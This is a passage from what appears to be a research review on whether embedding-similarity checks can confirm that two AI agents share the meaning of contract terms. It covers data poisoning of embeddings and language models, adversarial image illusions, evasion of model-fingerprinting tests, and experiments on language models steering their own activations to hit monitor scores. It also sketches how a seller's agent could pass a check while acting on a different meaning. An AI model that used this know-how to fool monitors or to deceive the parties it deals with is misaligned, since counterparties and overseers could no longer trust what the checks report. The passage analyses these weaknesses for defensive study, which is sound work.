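| German | 76% | 51% | 92% | 64% |
| Italian | 69% | 58% | 82% | 78% |

The success rates count only targets that the map translated correctly. For the nearest word, they correspond to about 30 of the 50 invented words in Spanish, 19 in German and 20 in Italian.

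An attacker can therefore choose the answer that a per-term check returns. Searching the whole vocabulary doesn't help the buyer, because the word does lie closest to the chosen counterpart. Holding the tested term out when fitting the map doesn't help either, because the map was already sound. It was fitted to 5,000 known pairs, all ordinary words with correct translations.

A more accurate map should help the attacker, because it carries the false neighbour across more faithfully. Schuster and colleagues report that attacks were more successful where translation was better. The Spanish results fit this, but the German map was more accurate than the Italian one and yielded about the same number of successes. Three languages are too few to settle how strong the effect is. But the reasoning is sound for a rotation, which preserves angles, so better alignment would not protect the buyer.

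### Why poisoning usually changes the behaviour too

These experiments show only half of what a false match requires. The attacker controlled a word's position, but the systems that used the word then acted according to its new position.

Schuster and colleagues showed this with a search engine for CVs that expands each query with the nearest neighbours of its words. They added an invented word to a CV and poisoned the corpus so that the word became the nearest neighbour of a search term such as "iOS". For searches on the target term alone, the CV's median rank rose from 88th to 1st. The company names that moved towards place names were also labelled as places. Neither system had a separate rule to keep its behaviour the same when the geometry changed.

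Suppose the seller tried this on the buyer. The seller's agent uses the handover meaning of "delivered" and does not disguise this in its vectors. The seller spreads text in which "delivered" appears near "dispatched" and "collected", and the buyer's developer trains on it. The buyer's "delivered" moves, and the two terms match. The match would be genuine, because the buyer's agent would now also tend to pay at handover. The buyer would still lose money, because its agent would no longer use the word as the buyer does.

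A false match could arise if the buyer's agent used one model for the check and another for its decisions. For example, it might take its vectors from a poisoned public embedding model and decide about payments with a language model trained on other data. The check would pass because "delivered" has moved in the embedding model, but the agent would still withhold payment until the parcel arrived. A seller could also poison its own model, which would require no access to anyone else's data. The seller would then need a separate action rule to supply the handover meaning, as in the construction that swaps $r$ for $r'$.

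The translation results also come from conditions that favor an attacker. An invented word has no earlier uses for the added text to outweigh, and a static embedding has only one vector to move. The alignment relied on known pairs, which kept the map accurate while a single word changed.

### Matching entities instead of words

Poisoning can also prevent correct matches. A knowledge graph is a database of entities, such as people and cities, linked by relations. Entity alignment finds the entities in two graphs that refer to the same real object. Liu, Hua and colleagues (2022) explain in *High-quality Task Division for Large-scale Entity Alignment* that current methods usually compute each entity's vector from its neighbours in the graph. These methods learn from a set of known pairs and match the remaining entities by the distance between their vectors. This works because matching entities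 are likely to have matching neighbours.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack against Cross-lingual Knowledge Graph Alignment*, attacked this process by adding and deleting relations. Their method uses the gradients of a trained alignment model to find changes that push the vectors of true pairs apart. It also moves the attacked entities into crowded regions, where many similar entities could be the nearest match and an altered one is hard to notice.

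They tested the attack on graphs in Chinese, Japanese and French, each paired with an English one. Every pair of graphs had 15,000 known correspondences, of which 30% served for training and the rest for testing. The table gives the share of test entities whose true counterpart ranked first, before and after Zhang and colleagues changed 5% of the relations:

| Alignment method | Chinese–English | Japanese–English | French–English |
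|---|---|---|---|
| AttrGNN | 0.796 → 0.497 | 0.783 → 0.579 | 0.919 → 0.643 |
| RNM | 0.841 → 0.525 | 0.872 → 0.618 | 0.938 → 0.644 |
| REA | 0.792 → 0.538 | 0.799 → 0.621 | 0.812 → 0.681 |

The damage depended on the choice of relations. With the same budget, the weakest rival attack reduced AttrGNN's accuracy on Chinese–English only from 0.796 to 0.726. REA, designed to detect noise in the known pairs, lost the least accuracy on all three datasets.

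The attack doesn't control which wrong entity becomes the match, so a seller can't use it alone to match "delivered" to the counterpart it wants. But the attack could help a seller indirectly. If many honest terms began to fail the buyer's threshold, the buyer might relax it to do any business at all, and a bad term could then pass too.

Entities are also easier to disturb than words. In these graphs, entities average 2.3 to 2.9 relations each, and Zhang and colleagues recommend changing two or three per entity. That can replace most of the model's information about an entity, whereas a common word appears in thousands of contexts. The attack also altered both graphs, while a seller normally controls only its own side.

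A correct match also means something different in the two cases. Two entries for Lyon either refer to the same city or they don't, regardless of how anyone uses them. No outside object determines whether two agents' entries for "delivered" match, and the correspondence is useful to the buyer only if both agents act on the same meaning.

### Changing one input and leaving the model alone

An attacker can also place a single input where it wants without touching the training data. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, studied models such as ImageBind, which represent images, sounds and text in one space. They made tiny changes to an image so that its vector moved towards a text they had chosen. If $\theta$ is the model, $x$ the image, $\delta$ the change and $y$ the text, the attack minimises

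$$1 - \cos\big(\theta(x+\delta),\, \theta(y)\big)$$

subject to a limit on how much any pixel can change.

In ImageBind, ordinary images have an average cosine similarity of 0.29 with their correct labels. When the researchers changed each pixel by at most 1 part in 255, the altered images had a similarity of 0.57 with a false label, and ImageBind assigned that label to 93% of them. With changes of up to 16 parts in 255, the similarity was 0.96 and the attack always succeeded.

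A similarity of 0.96 should make a buyer suspicious, since honest pairs score far lower. But an attacker can avoid such a high score by stopping as soon as the false label is the nearest one. The researchers did this in a version of the attack that relied only on querying the model and seeing its output vectors. They succeeded 98% of the time with an average similarity of 0.26, slightly below that of honest pairs.

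Those weaker illusions come close to the missing half of a false match. They fooled the nearest-label test, but an image generator given the same vectors almost never produced the target. A vector can therefore pass a nearest-neighbour test while a system that reads it acts on something else. This mismatch was a failure for the attackers, who wanted the generator to follow the false meaning, but it would suit a seller. With more queries, the similarity rose to 0.37 and the generator produced the target in 38% of cases.

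The attack also works on models that the attacker can't inspect. Illusions built against two public models fooled ImageBind every time and AudioCLIP, a similar model, 90% of the time. A combination of the two approaches succeeded on 42% of the examples against Titan, a commercial embedding model from Amazon, and cost an average of about $108 per 100 images.

An illusion changes an item of evidence without moving the term. A seller could submit a photograph of a parcel in a van, altered so that its vector lies next to that of "parcel at the front door". Even if the seller had committed to its model in advance, this wouldn't break the commitment, because the model is unmodified and the vector is its true output. The buyer can prevent the trick for probe inputs by supplying the files itself, but not for proof of delivery. A single word is harder to disguise this way because a changed letter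 is visible.

Compressing the images as JPEGs cut the attack's success to 5% on ImageBind and 27% on AudioCLIP. Once Zhang, Jha and colleagues included compression in the optimisation, success rose again to 88% and 94%. Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, used a generative model to produce several cleaned versions of an input and combined the results. This reduced success on ImageBind to nearly zero. The JPEG results suggest that an attacker who optimises against the defence would be a harder test.

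### Poisoned language models

Modern language models give "delivered" a different vector in each sentence, so an attacker no longer has a single point to move. Most research on poisoning these models measures changes in their output. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) defines the attacker's aim as a change in the model's output, which can be a specific word or a whole concept. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned chat models, tests whether a model inserts a fixed string such as "Guatemala" or any member of a class such as the countries of Central America. Attackers can precisely control what a model writes, but these tests don't measure where the word ends up in the embedding space.

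Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, come nearest to changing the meaning of a term in a language model. They continued training Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on texts about 52 facts and varied the share of texts that stated a false alternative. When asked what hockey players hit, one model answered "puck" before it was poisoned and "ball" afterward.

When 10% of the texts were false, the models preferred the false answer in 5–9% of cases. The rate was 27–33% when half were false and over 55% when at least 90% were. The training texts covered only these facts, so the percentages of false texts describe the balance between true and false statements about a fact, not the share of a whole corpus an attacker must control. A seller would have to outweigh ordinary uses of "delivered", much as Schuster and colleagues had to outweigh ordinary uses of company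 names.

The false answers carried over only imperfectly to other languages. In the static embeddings, one poisoned English word translated as planned into three languages because every map started from the same vector, but a language model has no single vector that every translation must pass through.

To find where the change occurs, Churina and colleagues also read each layer as if it were the model's last and compared the scores of the true and false answers. When at least half the texts were false, the reversal was concentrated in the late layers, from about the 25th to the last, the 36th. A CKA comparison of the poisoned and clean models' representations showed some drift but no general collapse.

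If poisoning mainly changes the late layers, a buyer who compares a term's vectors in an earlier layer might still find a match, even though the model's answers follow the new meaning. A seller's developer could then produce a false match by ordinary training, without designing a separate action rule. The experiment doesn't establish this, because reading early layers as if they were the last layer can miss changes that later layers act on, and CKA barely registers a single misplaced term. Nobody in the study translated individual terms into another model's space.

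Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested much smaller doses in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, trained from scratch. The poison favoured one of two competitors, such as Boeing or Airbus, and made up between 0.001% and 0.1% of the training tokens. The models shifted towards the favoured company on prompts they had not seen in training. Later training on clean conversations removed much of this shift, and more of it in larger models. About 40% remained in the smallest model, but less than 15% in one with 709 million parameters. A preference between two companies is also simpler to teach than a different use of a contract term.

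Control over position has carried over best to models trained by contrastive learning. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), a review, cites work by Carlini and Terzis in which poisoning less than 0.1% of the training data was enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a marker the attacker chooses. In these models, the poison alters the geometry as well as the final decisions. In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025), the researchers paired marked images with sentences such as "a photo of a dog" so that their vectors would coincide. They made the poison from 250 images, 0.05% of the training set. The attack succeeded in 99–100% of cases when they fine-tuned existing models and in 93.1% when they trained one from scratch.

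These attacks move any image that carries the marker, but the seller needs to move one ordinary word without moving the rest of the vocabulary. That may be difficult in a neural text encoder, where all words share the same weights. In *DisarmRAG* (2025), shifting one query's vector without limiting the size of the shift reduced ordinary retrieval by up to 67%.

So control over single terms carries over only partly. Researchers can change a language model's answers about a chosen subject and place marked inputs at a chosen point in a shared space. None of these experiments moved an ordinary term in a contextual text model and then tested whether it matched the attacker's chosen counterpart in a separately trained model.

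### What filtering removes

A buyer's developer could try to remove poisoned text before training, but counting words doesn't reveal much. In the translation attack, the added text raised a target word's frequency by at most 3%, and new words appear in public text all the time.

The added sequences are ungrammatical, which makes them easier to find. Schuster and colleagues used the language model GPT-2 to measure each sentence's perplexity, which is high for unlikely sequences of words. On a sample of 2 million tweets, a threshold that removed 80% of the attack text also removed 20% of the real tweets. When the researchers built the attack text from short phrases that occurred in the corpus, removing 80% of it would also remove 70% of the real tweets.

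They also simulated a defender willing to throw away half the corpus. This stopped the original attack for most words but barely helped against the version built from existing phrases. The median invented word was still its target's second nearest neighbour, and its average cosine similarity to the target fell only from 0.75 to 0.63. A current model would probably judge sentences better than GPT-2, but an attacker can also use a current model to write fluent text, so it isn't clear which side has gained.

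Graf and colleagues measured how much an attacker's text would survive the filters that developers already use. They assumed the attacker posts comments on public web pages, and simulated this on pages from Common Crawl, a large archive of the web. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three gives

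$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13% of all pages. They cite an earlier finding that 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. At this survival rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training data, and only about 6,500 of those pages would have comments.

Changing the meaning of a common word is likely to take much more. If a comment has 50 tokens and a page has 1,000, even an attacker who posted on every page with comments would supply only about 0.0065% of the training tokens, near the lower end of the doses that Graf and colleagues tested.

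The filters hardly distinguished the poison from what it replaced. They passed 7.2% of pages with their natural comments and 5.5% of the altered pages, a difference the researchers didn't consider significant. Some developers also have a language model rewrite their training text. Rewriting removed attacks that relied on nonsense strings or repeated instructions, but about two thirds of the false claims survived. A sentence such as "the parcel counts as delivered once the driver has it" gives a quality filter no basis for rejection, because it is grammatical and plausible, and in some contracts it is true.

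The buyer can test its own model more easily by comparing the neighbours of "delivered" with those in a model trained before the seller had any reason to interfere. A sudden change in the neighbours would not prove poisoning, but the buyer could use it to decide which terms to define in the contract.

### Attacks on unsupervised alignment

There appears to be no published attack on vec2vec-style alignment. The methods date only from 2025, and relevant papers may be easy to miss, so this is weak evidence that the methods are safe. Security researchers have mostly treated alignment as a tool for the attacker. *LAGO* (2025) describes an approach to reconstructing text from stolen vectors in which the attacker trains a decoder for its own embedding model and fits a linear map between the victim's vectors and its own. Dar points out that unsupervised alignment could extend attacks to unknown proprietary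 models.

A poisoned term would probably pass an unsupervised check, as it did the supervised one. Moving one word hardly changes the cluster centres or provisional matches that mini-vec2vec relies on, so its map would stay accurate and place the word among its new neighbours. The effect on vec2vec is harder to predict because its translator is nonlinear and can treat different regions of the space differently.

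Jha and colleagues also translated vectors to and from CLIP, a model of images and text, although less accurately than between text models. An illusion, such as an altered image that lies near the wrong sentence in CLIP's space, could therefore keep its false position after translation into a text model's space.

To attack the map itself, an attacker would have to rearrange whole clusters until a wrong pairing of their centres fitted better than the right one. The resulting map would misplace uncontroversial terms as well as "delivered", and a buyer that tested a few of them would notice. A seller that cares about only one word can move that word and leave the map intact, so it has no reason to take that risk.

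## Representation comparison in use: copied models and interacting agents

Developers and researchers already compare the representations of finished models for practical purposes, such as tracing copied language models. In that case the party being tested has a motive to cheat, so it is closer to the buyer's problem than most experiments on similarity scores are.

### Tracing copied models

Many companies publish their models' weights under a licence, and some developers have presented a retrained version of such a model as their own work. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests for this by giving both models the same 200 items from the TruthfulQA question set and comparing their hidden vectors with CKA. With Llama-2-7b as the original, the models derived from it scored 0.9585 on average and unrelated models scored 0.2361.

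REEF also held up against common ways of disguising a copy. A copier can reorder a model's hidden dimensions and adjust the weights so that the output stays the same. This reduced the similarity score from a direct comparison of weights to zero, but CKA stayed at 1 because reordering dimensions doesn't change any inner product. Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama-2 on a further 700 billion tokens, still scored 0.9962. The lowest scores, 0.67 and 0.62, came from comparing a merged model with two of the three differently designed models it was made from.

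Zhang, Liu and colleagues then tried to evade their own check by retraining a small model, OPT-1.3B, with a penalty for resembling the original. The similarity didn't fall when they combined the penalty with an ordinary training task. Training on the penalty alone lowered it, but the model then answered everything with strings such as "and and and". They conclude that a copier can't escape this way. However, their penalty measured the CKA between the two models' logits, which directly determine the output, so the damage to the model is unsurprising. Davari and colleagues had lowered the CKA of hidden layers in image classifiers with little loss of accuracy, so a copier who targeted hidden vectors might do better.

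A more recent method compares attention, the weights that determine how much a language model draws on each earlier token. *ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 60 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "never" or "always" in a statement about whether parallel lines intersect. For each pair, it subtracts one sentence's table of attention weights from the other's and keeps the three largest singular values of the difference in every part of the network. It then computes the CKA between the two models' lists of values.

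With the subtraction, derived models averaged 0.99 and unrelated ones 0.16. Without it, the averages were 0.88 and 0.37, so removing what the two sentences have in common made the groups much easier to separate. A buyer could likewise compare the difference between the vectors for "the parcel is in the van" and "the parcel is at the door", rather than the vectors for whole situations. This would remove most of what the two agents agree on anyway.

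### Small samples and false matches

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, question whether a high CKA is evidence of copying. They generated two unrelated sets of 200 random vectors, each with 8,192 dimensions, and got a CKA of 0.976, which is higher than the average for REEF's derived models.

This is an extreme case of the chance similarity between wide models that Gröger and colleagues corrected for. It arises because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With $d$ dimensions, a vector's inner product with itself is about $d$, while its inner product with another vector is typically only about $\sqrt{d}$ in size. Both tables of inner products therefore have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, and they look alike whatever the vectors represent. For $n$ inputs, the numerator of CKA is about $nd^2$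 and the denominator about $nd^2 + n^2d$, which gives

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{d}{d+n} = \frac{8192}{8392} \approx 0.976$$

This matches the measured value. With 4,096 dimensions, a buyer comparing 200 contract terms would get a score of about 0.95 from random vectors, and would need nearly 78,000 terms to lower it to 0.05.

The remedy is to ignore each input's similarity to itself. Tang and colleagues set the diagonals of the two tables to zero, call the results $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$, and replace the numerator of CKA with

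$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L) + \frac{\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde K\mathbf{1}\;\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde L\mathbf{1}}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf{1}\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The first term multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and the other two take over the job of centring. They change the denominator in the same way. For the random vectors, the score fell from 0.976 to 0.001.

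The correction makes much less difference in real models. Tang and colleagues repeated the REEF test on the basic and instruction-trained versions of seven models, such as Llama-3.1-8b and Mistral-7b. With the correction, the average score for unrelated pairs fell only from 0.718 to 0.646. Real vectors vary mostly along a few directions, so the participation ratio $D$ replaces $d$ in the formula above. If $D$ were 16, unrelated vectors would score only about 0.07 by chance with 200 inputs.

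So most of the similarity between these unrelated models was real. To find its source, Tang and colleagues used the corrected score to compare the seven basic models before and after training. The trained models averaged 0.69, and the same architectures with random weights averaged 0.46. Training clearly makes models more alike, but a buyer shouldn't attribute the whole score to shared meaning, because untrained networks already reach two thirds of it.

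For tracing copies, this convergence causes false accusations. One small Qwen model was more similar to a larger Qwen model from another generation (0.685) than to its own instruction-trained version (0.674). In a larger test with 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, both older methods performed far worse than their developers had reported:

| Method | Unrelated average, developers' own test | Unrelated average, Tang and colleagues | Derived average, Tang and colleagues | Unrelated pairs correctly rejected at a threshold of 0.5 |
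|---|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | 0.236 | 0.728 | 0.889 | 0% |
| AttnDiff | 0.165 | 0.751 | 0.988 | 28.6% |

Small-sample bias can't explain the gap for REEF, because the original test used the same uncorrected score and the same number of inputs. The choice of models may matter more, since the original tests mostly compared other models with Llama-2-7b, while Tang and colleagues used newer families, which may have converged further. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested REEF on 33 unrelated models with a threshold of 0.5, it wrongly flagged none of them as copies. Tang and colleagues found that it flagged all 672 pairs at the same threshold. A threshold that a buyer set using one group of agents could therefore be useless for another.

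Tang and colleagues propose a different fingerprint, which measures how much each layer changes the vector it receives. If $h^{(l)}$ is the vector that enters layer $l$, the main quantity is

$$\rho^{(l)} = \frac{\lVert h^{(l+1)} - h^{(l)}\rVert}{\lVert h^{(l)}\rVert}$$

They add the change in this ratio from one layer to the next and the total distance from the starting vector. Derived models averaged 0.887 and unrelated ones 0.248, and a threshold of 0.5 separated them without error. But this fingerprint can't check for a shared meaning, because it classes independently trained models as unrelated however well they agree. The buyer's method depends on convergence between independently trained models, which also makes copies hard to trace.

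### Looking different and looking alike

Evidence that a check holds up against model copiers doesn't show that it holds up against a seller that fakes a shared meaning. A copier tries to make a model look different from the original without changing its behavior, whereas the seller needs vectors that look the same as the buyer's even though it will decide differently about one term.

Llemma's score of 0.9962 is a success for REEF because the method still recognises the model after heavy retraining. But that retraining gave Llemma a new speciality and barely lowered the score, so a new meaning for one term would probably not lower it much either.

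The effort required also differs. A copier has to remove similarity from nearly every input while keeping the model useful, whereas the seller starts with whatever similarity ordinary training produces and has no reason to remove it. To learn how hard it is to fake a match, researchers would have to train an unrelated model to pass as a relative of a chosen one, and none of these three papers reports such an experiment. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work on false ownership claims, where someone profits from a match between unrelated models, but they only test attacks meant to avoid a match.

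Those attacks do show that an attacker's success depends heavily on knowing the test inputs. Tang and colleagues let an attacker who knew their method retrain two models for 1,000 steps on 200 questions the attacker chose. Similarity to the original fell towards −1, the lowest possible value, on those questions, but never dropped below 0.5 on the owner's private questions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in one pair of Gemma models. After they trained on 12 of the 60 sentence pairs, the CKA on those 12 fell from 0.992 to 0.738, but it was still 0.991 on a fresh set of 60. Their attack reduced differences in attention rather than targeting CKA directly, and it ran for only 96 steps, so a more determined attacker might achieve more.

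Training towards a match might also work best on inputs known in advance. If so, private probe sets would help with most terms, but not with "delivered", because the seller knows the buyer will test it.

Small-sample bias is a more serious problem for the buyer than for the owner of a copied model. A developer falsely accused of copying will contest the accusation and can produce training records. But when two agents match by accident, the seller has no reason to object, and the buyer discovers the mistake only when a parcel goes missing.

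The per-term check has a similar fault. If 200 vectors are nearly perpendicular and equally long, a rotation can move them almost exactly onto any other 200 such vectors, in any order. A buyer that fits its map to all 200 terms and then tests the same terms would see nearly all pass, even if the seller had sent random numbers. This is another reason to leave each tested term out of the fit, since random vectors would then pass no more often than chance.

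### Similar models in cooperative games

In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether representational similarity predicts how two agents deal with each other. They had 23 open-weight language models from eight families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, play together in all 276 possible pairs, including each model with a copy of itself.

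They measured similarity separately from the games. For each text in a probe set, they took the last token's vector at every layer, computed linear CKA between every layer of one model and every layer of the other, and averaged the results. The scores ranged from 0.106 to 0.92 on Wikipedia passages. They repeated this with two sets of mathematics problems and with TruthfulQA. They also tried three other versions of CKA, two of them corrected for small samples, and found the same trends, so small-sample bias doesn't explain their results.

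Four games measured cooperation. The last column shows how much the outcome rose, according to the researchers' model, for an increase in CKA from 0 to 1. The ranges cover the four probe sets.

| Game | Rules | Increase in outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Word guessing | One model picks a secret word and gives a one-word clue, and the other guesses | 58–88% |
| Public good | Each player puts money into a pot, which grows by 30% and is split equally | 30–35% |
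| Divide a dollar | Each player demands a share, and both get nothing if the demands exceed $1 | 14–30% |
| Beauty contest | Each player names a number and aims for two thirds of the average | 3–5% |

The real pairs do not cover the whole similarity range from 0 to 1. Correct guesses rose by about 66% from the least similar pairs to the most similar.

Some models are simply better players than others, and each model appears in many pairs, so an ordinary correlation would have been misleading. Potter and colleagues instead fitted

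$$Y_{ij} = \alpha + \beta\cdot\mathrm{CKA}_{ij} + u_i + v_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

where $Y_{ij}$ is the outcome for models $i$ and $j$, $u_i$ and $v_j$ capture each model's general tendency, and $\beta$ is the effect of similarity.

One drawback was that more similar pairs produced fewer distinct responses in four writing tasks, with the largest drop for haiku. The quality of the responses didn't change measurably.

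The researchers then tested whether similar models score well just because they make the same choices. In the public good and dollar games, CKA still predicted the outcome after they controlled for the gap between the two players' choices. In the beauty contest it didn't, probably because the best strategy in that game is to name zero, whoever the partner is. Differences in general ability, measured by a standard knowledge test, didn't explain the trend either.

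In a further analysis, the researchers controlled for whether the two models were identical, came from the same family, shared a tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) or differed in size. CKA remained the strongest predictor of cooperation, but the estimated difference in cooperation between the least and most similar pairs was only 0.06 standard deviations. That figure may understate the effect within each game if the researchers pooled games with very different scales before standardising.

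Word guessing comes closest to testing a shared meaning. In one round, a Falcon model chose "moon" and gave the clue "night", and its partner, gpt-oss-20b, guessed "midnight". Both models can presumably define all three words, but they linked the clue to different words. This kind of mismatch can lower the score even if both models would apply a contract term in the same cases.

It is also unclear what CKA measured. The lowest score, 0.106, was between two models from the Gemma family, with 4 and 12 billion parameters. It seems unlikely that these two differ more in their understanding of words than any two models from rival companies. A few unusually long vectors might explain the low score.

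### Why the correlation may not survive a reward

The study gives a buyer some reason to prefer similar partners when it knows nothing else about them and none of them has altered its vectors to look similar. In the public good and dollar games, a model could gain by exploiting its partner but not by looking similar, because the researchers computed CKA themselves and neither player saw it. The study also provides no evidence about individual terms.

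It also doesn't establish that similar representations cause cooperation. Potter and colleagues suggest that CKA may be a proxy for things they couldn't measure, such as overlap in training data. If overlapping data produce both the similar representations and the cooperation, a seller that raises its CKA score by other means would not increase cooperation.

How much predictive value this destroys depends on who inflates their scores. Let $t$ be how far a seller really shares the buyer's meanings, and let its score be

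$$s = t + e + b$$

where $e$ is honest error and $b$ is what the seller adds to look similar. Assume that $t$ and $e$ are unrelated and each have a variance of 1. If nobody cheats, a seller whose score is one point higher has a $t$ that is half a point higher on average. If every seller adds the same amount, this relation doesn't change and the buyer only has to raise its threshold. If the amounts vary at random with a variance of 2, half a point falls to a quarter. And if the sellers that share the least add the most, so that each makes up its own shortfall exactly, the score contains nothing but error. The last case is the most worrying, because those sellers have the most to gain from a false match.

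Potter and colleagues also found that similarity in the first third of the layers best predicted cooperation, which they attribute to a shared basic understanding of words. Those layers are the furthest from the model's decisions, and the poisoning results of Churina and colleagues suggest that a changed meaning may barely show there. A similarity test on the layers that best predict cooperation between honest models could therefore be the easiest for a dishonest seller to pass.

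## Whether a language model can change its own representations on purpose

Most of the ways to produce a false match described so far need a person, either a developer who trains the seller's model or an attacker who adds text to a corpus. An owner can retrain a network so that its activations (the vectors it computes while processing an input) change but its behaviour stays much the same, as with the classifiers trained towards a chosen CKA. A deployed agent acting alone can't retrain itself because its weights are fixed, so it would have to shift its activations while running, using only the text in its prompt. Such a shift counts as deliberate here if the activations change in the way an instruction or a reward calls for, whether or not the model has anything like an intention.

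### Feedback about a hidden direction

In neurofeedback experiments, a person sees a score computed from their own brain activity and learns by trial and error to change it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted this design to models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They chose a direction $v$ in a model's activation space and gave the model sentences about moral and immoral behaviour. For each sentence, they averaged the activations over its tokens to get $\bar h$, computed the score $s = \bar h \cdot v$, and turned it into a label of 0 or 1. They then showed the model up to 256 labelled sentences, without naming the direction, and asked it to imitate one of the labels.

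In the explicit version of the task, the model wrote a new sentence. In the implicit version, the researchers inserted a sentence drawn at random, so any shift had to come from how the model processed words it hadn't chosen. They measured control by Cohen's $d$, the gap between the average scores under the two labels divided by their typical spread:

$$d = \frac{\bar s_1 - \bar s_0}{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_1 + \sigma_0)}$$

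The models had most control over the direction that best separates moral from immoral sentences, less over the principal components, and least over the components that explain little variance. Control grew with the number of examples and was generally stronger in deeper layers and larger models. In the explicit task, Llama-3.1 70B could sometimes push its activations along the moral direction beyond their usual range. Effects in the implicit task followed the same pattern but were much smaller, and close to zero in early layers. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that the controllable directions span a space with far fewer dimensions than the model's activation space.

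Control was also imprecise, since prompts aimed at one direction moved others too. An early principal component usually moved more when prompts targeted other directions than when they targeted that component.

A simple alternative explanation for the explicit task is that a model that sees kind sentences labelled 1 writes another kind sentence, and its activations follow from the words. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *In-Context Neurofeedback* and extend it to the implicit task, where the activations may reflect a moral sentence that the model was planning to write before the researchers inserted a different one. The vector has moved either way, which is what matters to a buyer. But planning a sentence can only shift the activations towards a broad theme, and a seller would need to move one term's vector to a particular position.

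Aoki and colleagues removed the examples and told four models to repeat the same sentence for 50 turns while trying to maximise a score. The score came from a probe, a simple classifier that estimates a property such as positive sentiment from the activations. Some sessions rewarded a high reading and others a low one. Of the 120 statistical tests, half concerned the activations and half the model's own verdict on the sentence. The final results differed in the expected direction in 45 of the tests. All the effects were small ($d$ below 0.5), and over half of the significant results came from the sentiment data. In the plotted sentiment sessions, the reading drifted upwards even when the scores were random.

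Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues tested both sides of this dispute in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (October 2026). They used 42 scores, most chosen to have no obvious relation to the text, and scaled each so that 100 points covered the 1st to the 99th percentile for ordinary sentences. They compared sessions with real scores against sessions with random ones.

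When the models could write freely, Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points on average and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. However, each moved another model's scores by similar amounts when it wrote the sentences and saw that model's scores. They had evidently learned which sentences raise or lower a score, which doesn't require access to their own activations. This skill wouldn't help the seller's agent in a per-term check if the buyer supplies the text.

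The researchers then inserted the same sentence at every turn, so that only the displayed scores could affect the result. Three of the ten models still showed control. After 30 turns, Qwen3.5-27B scored 1.8 points higher in sessions with instructions to maximise than in sessions with instructions to minimise. Gemma-4-31B showed a gap of only 0.4 points, and Qwen3.6-27B one of 1.1. The gaps for the other seven stayed within 0.2 points of zero.

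These effects are real but tiny. If the scores of ordinary sentences follow a bell curve, 100 points correspond to about 4.65 standard deviations, so the 1.8-point difference between trying to raise the score and trying to lower it is about 0.08 standard deviations. This difference is an average over 42 scores, so control of a particular direction could be larger, though Baldelli and colleagues trust only effects that remain after averaging.

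They repeated the experiment with classifiers for six properties, including truthfulness and formal style. Without a chain of thought (reasoning the model writes out before its reply), they observed control only in Qwen3.5-27B, which raised the score by about one point. On average over the six classifiers, no model lowered the score as instructed. With a chain of thought, no control lasted across turns.

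### Instructions that name a concept

Control is much stronger when the prompt names the concept. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, asked 25 open-weight models to copy a neutral sentence exactly while thinking, or not thinking, about something unrelated such as bread. To find the direction for "bread", they took the model's activation at the end of the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for a list of unrelated words. They then measured how far the activations moved along this direction while the model copied the sentence:

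$$d' = \frac{\text{mean with instruction} - \text{mean without}}{\text{standard deviation without}}$$

With the instruction to think about the concept, $d'$ ranged from 0.74 for GPT-OSS 120B to 16.06 for GLM 4.6V. Even a moderate shift can produce a large $d'$, because the neutral sentences never mention bread, so the activations hardly vary along the bread direction without the instruction.

The models could also adjust the intensity. When they were asked for a level from 1 to 4, the rank correlation between the requested and measured intensity was above 0.9 in 11 of the 25 models.

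Telling the models not to think about the concept mostly returned the activations to where they would have been if nobody had mentioned it. Few models went noticeably below that level, and the largest reduction was 1.45 standard deviations. The seller's agent would have to remove the handover meaning that its "delivered" already carries, which is harder. These experiments show that models can add an unrelated concept to a sentence, but not that they can remove a meaning a word already has.

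Models had only coarse control over where the shift occurred. They could strengthen their representation of the concept in a requested part of the sentence, most reliably at the end, but they didn't start or stop at the right word. They also couldn't confine the shift to punctuation, adjectives or a chosen layer. The effect was strongest on punctuation and words such as "the", and weaker on content words such as "delivered".

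The abilities to follow such an instruction and to learn from a score don't seem to go together, so a buyer couldn't infer one from a test of the other. Qwen3.5-9B had the third-highest overall result in the benchmark of Kowalski and colleagues but showed no control with a fixed sentence in the October study. Qwen3.6-27B showed some control in that study but had the third-lowest result in the benchmark.

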